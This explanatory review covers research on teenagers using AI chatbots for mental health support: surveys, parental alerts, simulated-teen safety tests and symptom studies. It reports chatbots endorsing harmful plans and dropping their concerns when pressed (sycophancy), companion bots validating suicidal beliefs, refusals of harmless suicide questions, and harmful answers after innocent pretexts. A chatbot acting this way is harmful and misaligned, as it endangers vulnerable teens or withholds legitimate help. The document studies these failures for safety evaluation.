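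The press release is probably right. Adele Wang, who directs research at Surgo, gave the most detailed account in *Youth and AI*, a news report by the radio station WCBM. She said that around half of the respondents had struggled with their mental health to some degree in the past two years, and that 12% of that half had discussed their concerns with AI. That is about 6% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 80 people.

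Surgo's figure of 6% is well below RAND's estimates, but Surgo asked a narrower question. Surgo's detailed results are also less certain because they come from fewer people. With 80 people, a result of 65% has a margin of error of about 10 points, even before weighting.

### The reasons young people give

According to The Jed Foundation's article, that 65% said they turned to AI because they had no one they trusted to confide in. They may therefore have had no one to tell about the chatbot either. The finding can't be extended to everyone in the RAND survey, because 28.0% of users there had told a friend and many had probably asked about ordinary stress.

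Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who hadn't known that they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely to have used AI for mental health support. Many young people said using AI was easier than talking to people in their lives and let them avoid burdening those people. Hannah Kemp of Surgo told MindSite News that even looking for a therapist means raising the subject with one's parents, which some young people don't want to do.

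Another possible reason is fear of what an adult might do. Saanvi Arora, a 21-year-old student and mental health advocate, told MindSite News that young people like not having to worry that saying the wrong thing to a chatbot will bring the police. This is one advocate's view, not a survey result, but chatbots and school counselors do differ in this respect.

Surgo's lead researcher told Hepburn that more than 80% of the young people surveyed still named parents as their main source of information, and that they wanted parents to listen more and lecture less.

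In Surgo's survey, about half of those who used AI for their mental health felt neutral or negative about the support, and a third wished they had not used it. In the RAND survey, 91.7% of users called the advice at least somewhat helpful. The two results may not conflict, because only Surgo offered a neutral option, and its respondents were people who said they were struggling. About a third had relied on AI alone, and they were more likely to be neutral or negative than those who also had professional support. Hepburn's interview and MindSite News report that 41% said the AI had not encouraged them to seek professional help, while The Jed Foundation's article gives the figure as about a third.

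McBain and colleagues say their result fits earlier research showing that teenagers use AI without their parents' knowledge. They cite *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (Yu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024). Between January and May 2024, Yu and colleagues interviewed seven teenagers, six of them boys, and 13 parents. They also analyzed 181 Reddit posts and comments that appeared to be by teenagers and about AI.

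Emotional support was the most common use discussed on Reddit. Teenagers wrote that a chatbot listened without judging them, and that they could talk about their feelings without putting pressure on anyone or damaging their social lives. Some were ashamed of having romantic relationships with chatbots, which gave them another reason not to tell anyone. Most of the parents interviewed knew little about their children's use of AI and thought they used only ChatGPT or no AI at all. Teenagers had often discovered companion chatbots through friends and TikTok advertisements that their parents never saw.

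This is good evidence of why a teenager might keep quiet, but it doesn't reliably show how many do. The emotional accounts came mainly from anonymous posters. Yu and colleagues could not interview their parents, some of whom may have known about the chatbot use.

### The argument over confidentiality

McBain and colleagues worry that when young people don't mention chatbots, clinicians can't correct inaccurate advice or watch for its effects. For example, a 16-year-old who feels better on an antidepressant might ask a chatbot whether she still needs it, and stop taking it when the chatbot agrees that she sounds well. When her symptoms return, her psychiatrist may conclude that the drug has failed and prescribe another, unless they ask whether she stopped taking it and why.

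Also, if a boy tells only a chatbot that he is thinking about suicide, no adult will see the clearest warning sign. The studies of parents and adolescents suggest that adults can't count on noticing suicidal thoughts in other ways.

Some teenagers will talk only if the conversation stays private. Worry about privacy is one of the main reasons teenagers with depression give for not getting treatment they felt they needed. Psychologist Joshua Goodman told CBS News that teenagers who are uneasy about discussing their sexuality with a parent may find it easier to ask AI, and that this isn't necessarily bad.

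Medicine has long accepted this argument. Experts recommend that teenagers spend part of a checkup alone with the doctor, and 68% of parents in the Mott Poll agreed that such talks are important. But 92% thought they should be able to see all of their teenager's medical records until age 18, and 39% were concerned that their teenager might get advice or treatment they disapproved of. Only 35% of the parents who attended the latest checkup said the doctor had spoken with their teenager alone. The most common reason for not having a private talk was that the doctor hadn't offered one (62%), while 11% said they were uncomfortable with it themselves.

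But a doctor who promises a teenager confidentiality makes exceptions for serious danger and is trained to recognize it. A teenager alone with a chatbot has privacy but no trained listener. The medical argument therefore supports private time with a clinician more strongly than it supports unsupervised use of a chatbot.

A chatbot's privacy keeps a teenager from a better source of help if she would otherwise talk to her aunt or a school nurse. If she would otherwise tell no one, the privacy does her little harm and may do her some good. Surgo's 65% suggests that many of the young people who were struggling would have told no one, or believed they would have.

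### Alerts to parents

An alert notifies a parent when software detects signs of danger in a teenager's conversation with a chatbot. It could have informed the ten or so parents in the small clinical study who had not recognized that their child was suicidal. The teenager also doesn't have to start a conversation she dreads.

The drawback is that teenagers who know about the alerts may stop confiding. In a hypothetical group of 100 teenagers in danger who confide in a chatbot, its replies lead 20 to tell an adult. If the company introduces alerts, 30 teenagers stop confiding, and the alerts bring effective help to half of the remaining 70, then 35 get help. If 70 stop confiding instead, only 15 get help, fewer than the 20 who told an adult without alerts. None of these surveys shows how many teenagers alerts would deter.

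The effect of an alert also depends on the parents. MindSite News reports that the heaviest users of AI in Surgo's survey included young people whose parents put them down or who had experienced violence at home. An alert to such a home could make things worse, and one that quotes the conversation might reveal a teenager's sexuality to a hostile father. False alarms would also do harm. A girl whose dark joke led to a family crisis would probably be more guarded afterward with both her parents and the chatbot.

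Alerting parents only to signs of serious danger is easier to defend than letting them read everything. It resembles the exceptions clinicians already make to confidentiality, and it keeps other conversations private. A company could also tell teenagers in advance what would trigger an alert, so that they don't feel tricked.

Reading a child's chatbot conversations is a poor substitute for being told about them. Some parents in the study by Yu and colleagues checked their children's chat histories by hand, which took time and invaded the children's privacy, and the children could edit the histories first. Yu and colleagues also cite earlier research that found teenagers strongly resented invasive controls, which could reduce trust and communication within the family.

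### Asking

McBain and colleagues recommend that parents, clinicians and educators consider asking young people about their use of chatbots and advising them on the strengths and limitations, but they don't suggest specific questions. Amber Childs, a psychologist at the Yale School of Medicine, told CBS News that adults should ask how teenagers use AI, not whether they do, and find out whether it has replaced other connections, coping skills and support. She advised parents to be curious and not just warn them.

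In the RAND survey, 27.7% of young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had also asked a chatbot for advice, so clinicians who ask about chatbot use will often hear yes. These users were no more likely than other chatbot users to have told someone about their use (adjusted odds ratio 1.01), but the confidence interval, from 0.43 to 2.35, is wide enough to include a large difference in either direction. If talking to a physician made no difference, one possible reason is that few physicians had asked about chatbots.

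The survey offers some evidence that young people will disclose their chatbot use when asked. Based on the weighted percentage, roughly 116 of the 184 users who told RAND about it had told nobody else. But they were answering a confidential questionnaire, which is easier than answering a doctor face to face.

Experience with checkups suggests the same thing. *An Electronic Teen Questionnaire, the eTeenQ, for Risk Behavior Screening* describes how three clinics tried out a 29-question form about risky behavior. Of 2,816 eligible adolescents, 74.5% completed it, and among the 1,632 whose answers the researchers analyzed, 95.7% answered every question. Those 1,632 had all agreed to take part in the research, so they were probably more forthcoming than the rest. About one in seven of those who completed the form did not agree to have their answers stored in their medical record, so privacy mattered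 to some of them.

The form did not cover chatbots, and its completion rate doesn't show whether the answers were honest or led to better care. To test that, clinics would have to ask about chatbots at a random half of visits, then compare the two groups of visits on what the clinics learned and how the patients fared.

Until someone does this, the best-supported advice is to ask young people in private. In the Mott Poll, 62% of parents who attended their teenager's latest checkup had filled out the screening and health history forms themselves, so answers to a chatbot question on those forms would mostly reflect what parents already know.

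## Tests with simulated teenagers in distress

To test chatbots' advice directly, researchers pose as teenagers in distress and score the replies. In these tests, chatbots have become much better at responding to explicit statements about suicide, but many still miss hints of danger or give in when the user keeps pressing. Companion chatbots do worse than most general-purpose ones.

### How the tests work

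Clinicians usually invent a teenager, often based on patients they have treated. They decide what has happened to her, what she will say at first, what she will hold back and what a good reply would include. A researcher then sends the opening message to a chatbot. In the simplest tests, the exchange ends with the first reply. In longer ones, the researcher continues from a script, or a second language model plays the teenager and adapts each message to the chatbot's last reply.

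Clinicians then score the replies, ideally without knowing which chatbot wrote them. They check whether the chatbot recognized the danger, refused harmful requests and referred the teenager to someone who could help. Large studies produce too many conversations for people to read, so a language model does most of the scoring. Researchers compare a sample of its scores with scores from clinicians.

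Tests that use a single message make chatbots easier to compare, because every chatbot receives the same words. But they can't show whether a chatbot detects that several mild remarks add up to something serious, or whether it keeps refusing when the teenager asks again. Longer conversations can show both, though they also give a chatbot more chances to fail. If 3% of its replies were unsafe, and each failure were independent of the others, about 46% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46). A failure rate per conversation therefore can't be compared with a failure rate per message.

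Researchers also need to send each message many times, because the replies vary. If 2% of replies are failures, a researcher who sends the message once will almost certainly miss the problem, while one who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even after 100 safe replies in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

### Direct questions about suicide

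In *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots for advice about a suicidal friend, since teenagers often present their own troubles as someone else's. In spring 2023, only one of three chatbots mentioned 988, the national crisis line. When the researchers repeated the questions in summer 2024 with newer versions and more chatbots, the replies were fuller and emphasized 988 more.

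In October 2024, a team led by RAND's Ryan McBain put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, for 9,000 replies in total, according to 404 Media. The questions ranged from very low to very high risk and did not come from simulated teenagers. HealthDay reports that none of the chatbots directly answered a very high-risk question. But they hardly distinguished between the lower risk levels. The odds of a direct answer to a high-risk question were not statistically different from the odds for a very low-risk one.

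The chatbots also differed in how cautious they were. Compared with ChatGPT, Gemini had about a tenth the odds of answering directly, and Claude had twice the odds. Gemini's caution would protect some people but frustrate others, such as a student who needs suicide statistics for a health class. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the text-based helpline Crisis Text Line, describes tests in which chatbots refused to answer even harmless questions about suicide. It also cites another study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content.

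### Hints and pressure

Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, tested whether chatbots would oppose a teenager's bad ideas. He played three troubled teenagers in conversations with 10 chatbots, some general-purpose and others built for therapy, companionship or role-play. He presented each chatbot with six harmful proposals, such as a boy's plan to drop out of high school during a manic episode. During the conversations, he praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a clear position.

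He reports that they endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, although both of his tables add up to 20. All 10 opposed trying cocaine, and nine opposed taking a knife to school. But nine endorsed a depressed girl's plan to spend a month in her room without speaking to another person. Three supported a plan she described with a euphemism for suicide, which they apparently did not recognize.

Several chatbots raised concerns at first but agreed when Clark pressed them, which is consistent with sycophancy. Because he chose the scenarios, held the conversations and scored them himself, the study is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they do. Six proposals per chatbot are also too few to rank the products reliably.

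Zuromski and colleagues describe a similar test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that used a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot produced harmful content 44% of the time. When it refused, the researchers gave an innocent reason for asking, and in many cases it then answered.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) assessed the November 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The organization's researchers worked with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab and used teen accounts for every product except Claude, which does not allow users under 18. All four chatbots had improved markedly at handling direct statements about suicide and self-harm in short exchanges. They generally responded seriously and gave a crisis line number.

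The chatbots did worse when the signs of illness came out gradually. When one tester described a symptom of an eating disorder, Meta AI raised that possibility but dropped it after the tester blamed an upset stomach. Gemini responded enthusiastically to a tester who had described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have built a device that predicted the future. Claude was better at connecting scattered signs and at returning to the concern when the tester changed the subject. The assessment gives examples but no failure rates, so it doesn't show how typical these exchanges were.

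Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues reached a more mixed verdict on chatbots' answers to questions about eating, weight and appearance in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*. They thought chatbots could be a supportive source of information but needed to remove problematic content and direct vulnerable users to help more reliably.

### Companion and general-purpose chatbots

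The clearest comparison from 2025 is *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, by Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues. They tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, including 15 companion chatbots. One researcher held three conversations with each chatbot, posing as a teenager who had suicidal thoughts in one, had been sexually assaulted in another and was using drugs in the third. Two pediatricians then scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot each came from.

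| Share of conversations | General-purpose (30) | Companion (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate advice | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Highest rating for empathy | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Easiest to understand | 96.7% | 71.1% |
| Recognized the need for professional or emergency care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

Three conversations with the same chatbot are not independent, so the study's 75 conversations provide less evidence than 75 independent ones would. But the gap in appropriate advice would be hard to attribute to chance even if each chatbot counted only once. If 8 of 10 general-purpose chatbots and 3 of 15 companion chatbots passed, the P value would be about 0.005.

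The typical companion also had far fewer visits, 1.8 million a month compared with 152 million for the typical general-purpose chatbot. An accompanying commentary, Giovanelli and Roundfield's *Artificial Agents and Genuine Risk* (2025), deals with adolescents' vulnerability to both kinds of product.

The gap persisted in 2026. Liao, Lim and colleagues, most of them at a Singapore government agency, tested the public versions of six products between May and July for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026). A language model played six people, two of them teenagers, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Another model read the 960 conversations and gave each harmful reply one or more red flags, for instance because it validated a harmful belief or took the place of professional care.

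| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more red flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bullying character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

These percentages cover all six people. With the two teenagers who were thinking about suicide but not planning it, companion chatbots averaged 10.6 red flags per conversation and general-purpose chatbots averaged 4.2. Grok, a general-purpose chatbot made by xAI, scored about as badly as the companion chatbots, so the type of product is only a rough guide to its safety.

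The therapist character had the highest rate in the table, so a 15-year-old who chose it over the best friend because its name and manner seemed more responsible would be no safer.

Grok recognized the danger in 85.0% of conversations but produced harmful replies in most of them. Companion chatbots often responded without judgment but rarely made a crisis referral (5.4%, compared with 82.9% for general-purpose chatbots). Zuromski and colleagues suggest that companies design companions to keep users engaged, which may conflict with setting limits in a crisis. Liao and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their data whether the failures come from training, the company's instructions to its chatbot or other product features.

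Six experts approved the definitions of the flags used in scoring, but their approval does not show how accurately the judging model applied them. The differences between products are large enough that they would remain despite many scoring errors, though the exact percentages might change.

### Current models and simulated teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on current models. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges with a chatbot. When the chatbot offered help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and had the teenager reply differently in each copy, for example by accepting a refusal in one and pushing back in another. Because the copies were identical up to that point, differences in what followed could be traced to the teenager's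 reply.

The tests produced 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbot configurations. Another model scored the conversations against 22 criteria, such as responding to signs of suicide risk and not diagnosing mental illness. The researchers ran each scenario with and without instructions that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put a teenager's safety first. Overall, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria without the instructions and 24.9% with them.

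The next table shows five of the models. The figures for all criteria are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | All criteria, without instructions | All criteria, with instructions | Acute danger, without | Acute danger, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 14.0% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high reasoning (Meta) | 28.9% | 7.5% | 25.6% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 31.5% | 13.9% | 26.5% | 10.5% |
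| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 43.4% | 20.0% | 44.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 61.4% | 31.4% | 52.6% | 30.2% |

These are worst-case figures, because each scenario had about nine versions and a chatbot that failed a criterion in any version was counted as failing it for the whole scenario. In single conversations, the failure rates were roughly half as high. Without the instructions, chatbots failed 19.9% of criteria when the teenager accepted an offer of outside help and 23.7% when she declined it.

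The scenarios are also difficult cases, while many of the young people in the RAND survey probably asked about ordinary stress. Neither the 43.3% nor the 24.9% is an estimate of the share of real conversations that go wrong.

Models did much better on another benchmark, *K-Bench*, published two months earlier. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models with 200 fictional patients, whom they did not design specifically as teenagers. The best models scored above 95 out of 100 on handling risk. The results differ partly because the two benchmarks calculate scores differently. A chatbot that handles eight of nine versions of a scenario well averages 89%, but it fails under Mock and colleagues' rule.

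Both studies found chatbots weakest at exploring risk, which means asking the questions that show how much danger a person is in. In K-Bench, the average score was 79.9 for exploring risk, compared with 99.8 for clinical judgment. Mock and colleagues found that chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where such signs appeared. When a teenager had recently self-harmed, close to 75% failed to check for both injury and suicidal intent. This criterion allowed no partial credit, so a chatbot that asked about only one could fail.

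Mock and colleagues' data suggest that chatbots more often fail to treat a warning sign as a danger than overlook it. Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning text they generate before a reply. At the start of conversations, this text left out a warning sign only 1% of the time, but 30% of the time it mentioned the sign without treating it as a danger. Common Sense Media explains missed warning signs partly by saying that chatbots process each message somewhat independently, but language models process the earlier messages too.

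Recognizing the danger helped little unless the chatbot also planned what to do about it. Replies failed in 66% of cases when the chatbot's reasoning showed no recognition of the risk, 58% when it showed recognition but not a plan for every necessary step, and 14% when it showed both. When chatbots deliberately skipped a step, it was almost always because the teenager had refused help.

Chatbots also still give in under pressure, as Clark observed in 2025. Without the special instructions, pushback raised failure rates by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse and by 11.8 points on mental health diagnosis. In one conversation, a 16-year-old with nightmares about childhood abuse asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether they had post-traumatic stress disorder. The chatbot declined to diagnose and suggested ways to bring up the nightmares with the teenager's therapist. After the teenager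 complained several times about being sent away, the chatbot said the disorder was likely.

Responses to open statements of suicidal intent have improved the most. In Liao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 fully recognized the danger in 98.3% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and in all of those about planning. Five or more red flags appeared in 23.3% of its conversations about suicidal thoughts and 10.0% of those about planning. Grok's figures were 65% and 100%, so the improvement doesn't extend to every large company's product. Comparisons with 2025 are rough because the newer tests use different scenarios and stricter scoring.

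### Telling the chatbot the user's age

The special instructions in Mock and colleagues' study helped most with behavior that the instructions explicitly discouraged. A chatbot failed on emotional dependence if it encouraged a teenager to rely on it or did nothing to reduce that reliance. The instructions cut this failure rate from 54% to 15%, but many chatbots improved only to a partial pass, and the share that fully passed rose from about 4% to 18%. The failure rate for indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%.

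The instructions included both the user's age and rules for behavior, so the study can't show how much the age alone contributed. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, come closer to separating the two. They tested questions from simulated children aged 7 to 11 in three ways: with no sign of age, with hints that the writer was a child, and with explicit age instructions. Hints raised the scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, depending on the model and conditions, and explicit instructions added another 9.9% to 30.4%.

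A chatbot can use this information only if the product supplies it. When Common Sense Media tested teen accounts in 2025, ChatGPT adjusted its advice to the user's age. The other chatbots replied that they did not have the user's age, even when the tester had given it at registration. Mock and colleagues tested the models directly rather than through the apps teenagers use, and wrote their own instructions because companies keep many of theirs private. Teenagers with supervised accounts may therefore get safer replies than the study found, though those who have lied about their age may not.

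### Disagreement about the right reply

All these scores depend on clinicians' opinions of what a chatbot should have said. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate the same 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies rather than between raters. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum acceptable level. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

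Interviews showed that the three psychiatrists were applying different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. If a boy writes that he is tired of everything, a psychiatrist who puts safety first may want the chatbot to ask about suicide at once and give a crisis number. One who prioritizes engagement may worry that a scripted warning will end the conversation. An average of their scores would match neither view.

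Agreement looks much higher in K-Bench, where pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 89.4% of the time. Their task was narrower, because they checked for specific behaviors instead of judging a reply's overall quality. Chance could also account for much of the agreement. If two clinicians each passed 95% of items at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time. The clinicians agreed 65.7% of the time on the harder question of how severe a person's suicide risk was.

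The automated judge in Mock and colleagues' study has a similar problem. It matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of items, but most of those matches were about whether a criterion applied at all. Only 58 items tested how it scored actual replies, and its agreement on those, corrected for chance, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

A detailed checklist makes scoring more consistent, but someone still has to decide what goes on it. Many researchers count a crisis referral as a success, although none of the tests shows whether a real teenager would have called the number. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Conversational AI and young people's mental health*, argue that refusals and referrals may protect developers while failing to meet a teenager's immediate needs. They also warn that open-ended conversations with untested chatbots can reinforce harmful beliefs.

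This kind of disagreement casts more doubt on fine distinctions than on large ones. Few clinicians would defend a chatbot that encourages a suicide plan, but many could disagree about whether Claude was wrong to tell the 16-year-old that the disorder was likely.

### Simulated teenagers, company tests and human helpers

Four clinicians rated the model that played the teenagers in Mock and colleagues' study as very or mostly realistic in all 12 of their assessments, but no teenagers checked its messages. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with 50 conversations between real people and a chatbot and found substantial overlap. However, the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison provides little evidence of how people write when they are in danger.

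These tests also stop after about 20 exchanges, while a teenager may confide in the same chatbot every night for months. Arif and colleagues found that the quality of replies fell by as much as 0.96 points on a five-point scale within a simulated conversation, but tests this short can't show whether it would keep falling over months.

Many of the testers have a commercial interest in the subject. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of 610 mental health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use HealthBench in published reports on their own models. Among the 20 models compared, the best were statistically tied, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

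Mock and colleagues list another benchmark, MentalHealthBench, which shares several authors with HealthBench. Teenagers make up 21% of its cases. It scores one reply to a fixed conversation, so a company could report a good result on this kind of test without showing how its chatbot responds when a teenager pushes back.

Smaller companies are involved too. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an automated judge against six clinicians, all employed by Spring Health, which provides mental health care. If independent researchers publish their scenarios, others can check the work, but developers can also train a model to pass. Vowels and colleagues keep their test materials private to prevent this.

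Few researchers have tested human helpers with the same messages. Brewster told Science News, in *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, that it was hard to generalize about quality because his team had not compared the chatbots with clinicians. If school counselors replying by text failed 20% of Mock and colleagues' criteria, the best chatbots would look respectable, at least on this test, but if counselors failed only 2%, even GPT-6.1 Sol would look poor. A teenager's friends, who are often the realistic alternative, might fail far more of the criteria.

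One test, the Suicidal Ideation Response Inventory, does allow a comparison with people. It presents statements by a suicidal person along with possible replies, and the person taking it rates how appropriate each reply is. McBain (2025) gave it to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT and Claude matched or outperformed mental health professionals, while Gemini scored about as well as untrained school staff. All three rated replies more favorably than experts did, and Zuromski and colleagues point out that the models consistently overrated replies that sounded warm, even when experts considered those replies clinically inappropriate. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers did not test how the models themselves would respond to a suicidal person.

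## Whether chatbot use helps or harms: associations, follow-up studies and trials

To find out whether confiding in a chatbot helps teenagers, researchers have to measure how young people feel as well as how they use chatbots. Testing a chatbot on simulated conversations doesn't measure its effect on real users. Most researchers have relied on a single survey, and they consistently find that young people who talk to AI about their feelings have worse mental health than those who don't.

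### Surveys that measured symptoms

The largest of these surveys comes from Ontario, where 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 filled out anonymous questionnaires between May 2025 and March 2026, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. Of these, 8,408 (21.1%) had asked a chatbot for emotional support or relationship advice. Among those who had, 57.7% scored above the threshold for clinical-level emotional problems on a standard set of questions, compared with 29.2% of those who had not. Medical Dialogues, a news site for health professionals, gives the ratio as 1.98, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.91 to 2.04.

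By these figures, about 35% of all the students crossed the threshold, which is not the same as having a diagnosis. The gap between the groups is too large to be chance, but it shrank when the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, students' sense of mattering to others and use of AI for schoolwork. Clinical-level problems were 98% more common among emotional users before the adjustment and 26% more common after it.

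The 26% figure is better if loneliness both makes students feel worse and leads them to use chatbots, because adjusting for loneliness then removes a distortion. But if talking to a chatbot makes students lonelier, and that loneliness then causes other symptoms, adjusting for it leaves out part of the harm.

Students who used AI more for schoolwork also had somewhat more emotional problems. Help with an essay is unlikely to cause clinical-level distress, so something else, such as academic pressure or long hours online, may be linked to both. The same factor could explain part of the link between emotional problems and using AI for emotional purposes.

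Two studies of older groups found a similar pattern. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Highly Distressed Students Use AI for Mental Health* describes a survey of college students led by one of the hospital system's researchers. The survey covered 675 students at an art and design school and a large public university, according to Fordham University, where a co-author works. It found that 18% had used AI for mental health purposes. The rate was roughly double among students with moderate or severe depression, severe anxiety, or suicidal thoughts or behavior. Using AI for other things, such as schoolwork or planning a trip, was one of the strongest predictors, so familiarity with AI seems to matter along with distress.

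On November 30, 2026, researchers at Rutgers and Harvard reported a survey of 1,500 people aged 18 to 24. Of these, 34% had ever used AI for mental health support, and 27% had done so in the past month. Users had more depression and anxiety than non-users. They also talked more with friends and family, which doesn't fit the idea that chatbots replace other people, but they were no more likely to get professional help. This suggests an unmet need, since people with more symptoms should be getting more professional help.

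Other surveys have produced different results on professional care. In the RAND survey, McBain and colleagues found higher odds of chatbot use among people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health. *Use of AI for Health Purposes and Its Association with Anxiety*, which uses 2023–2024 data from American college students, reports that more anxious students were more likely both to use AI for health purposes and to see professionals.

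Among adults, the association extends to AI use of any kind. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in all 50 states for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. Frequent users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a news service for clinicians. The estimated increase in symptoms was 1.08 for daily users and 0.86 for those who used AI several times a day. If AI use caused depression, we would expect the heaviest users to have the larger increase, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence against a causal effect.

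### Three explanations that fit the same numbers

Distress may lead young people to use chatbots. For example, a boy who lies awake worrying might ask one for advice at 2 a.m.

Chatbot use may also make distress worse. A sycophantic chatbot can reinforce a depressed teenager's bleakest beliefs, and evenings spent typing to it can take time away from friends. A teenager who feels a little better after each conversation may put off seeing a counselor.

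The third possibility is that something else causes both. A student who has just moved to a new school may be low because she has no friends there, and may talk to a chatbot for the same reason. Poor access to care could also leave depression untreated and make a free chatbot more attractive. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students*, describe loneliness as the link between students' depression and their use of AI for company.

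All three could be true at once, and for different teenagers. A single survey can't separate them, because its results read equally well in either direction. The published percentages from Ontario imply roughly these numbers of students:

| | Clinical-level emotional problems | No such problems |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for emotional reasons | 4,850 | 3,560 |
| Did not | 9,160 | 22,200 |

Reading across the rows, 58% of emotional users had serious problems, compared with 29% of other students, which sounds like a warning about AI. Reading down the columns, 35% of students with serious problems had used AI for emotional reasons, compared with 14% of those without, which sounds like distressed students looking for help. The odds ratio is the same in both cases:

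(4,850 × 22,200) / (3,560 × 9,160) ≈ 3.3.

The table gives no reason to prefer one reading over the other. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around 3.3 without showing which came first. Adjustment can weaken the case for a shared cause only if the researchers measured that cause. Medical Dialogues does not list access to care among the traits the Ontario team adjusted for.

Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the Ontario analysis, said the results do not mean that AI causes the struggles, and that using it may instead be a sign that a young person needs more human support. Offering that support makes sense under any of the three explanations. But looking only at chatbot use would miss most students in trouble, because about 65% of the Ontario students with clinical-level problems had never used AI for emotional reasons.

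The Jed Foundation's school survey, which found poorer mental health among students who used AI when they felt bad, has the same limitation.

### Following the same people over time

Researchers can learn more by questioning the same people twice. In a common approach, they fit two equations:

later loneliness = a + b × earlier loneliness + c × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = d + e × earlier chatbot use + f × earlier loneliness

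If c is above zero, people who used chatbots more at the start ended up lonelier than others who had started out equally lonely. If f is above zero, people who were lonelier at the start increased their chatbot use more than others who had started out using chatbots the same amount. Both can be true, in which case chatbot use and loneliness increase each other.

Psychologist Anne Maheux and her colleagues at the University of North Carolina have studied middle schoolers in one state, the study group closest in age to the RAND survey's youngest respondents. Maheux told NPR in October 2026 that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health seek out AI, and that their use "may be exacerbating those mental health challenges instead of helping". The study had not yet been published, so outsiders could not check how large either effect was or how well the researchers had ruled out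 other causes. Eight months earlier, in an interview with Contemporary Pediatrics (2026), Maheux had called for this kind of research and said it should combine young people's own accounts with data on what they do.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a yearlong study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, also found effects in both directions, but on different measures. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but use did not predict a loss of connection. A single question is an unreliable measure of loneliness, since a bad day can change the answer, and the researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

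*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI for an average of 12 months. Earlier use did not directly predict later well-being. But people who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who were still heavy users at the end spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. The estimated effect through reduced in-person contact was tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations, which would move a person with average well-being down by less than one percentile point.

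Even that small effect may not be causal. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact and final well-being in the same follow-up survey, so, as in the Ontario study, it is unclear which changed first. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the follow-up, and coming to rely on a chatbot, or being put off by one, may have affected whether they replied.

The findings on habit are better supported. People who used chatbots more at the start later used them more for companionship and shared more personal information with them. They also had about twice the odds of still using chatbots a year later. A teenager who starts with homework questions could follow the same pattern, although the study can't show how often that happens.

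Follow-up studies also can't rule out a shared cause that arises between the two surveys. If a girl's best friend moves away after the first survey, she may feel lonelier and use ChatGPT more by the second, and the analysis would not account for the move.

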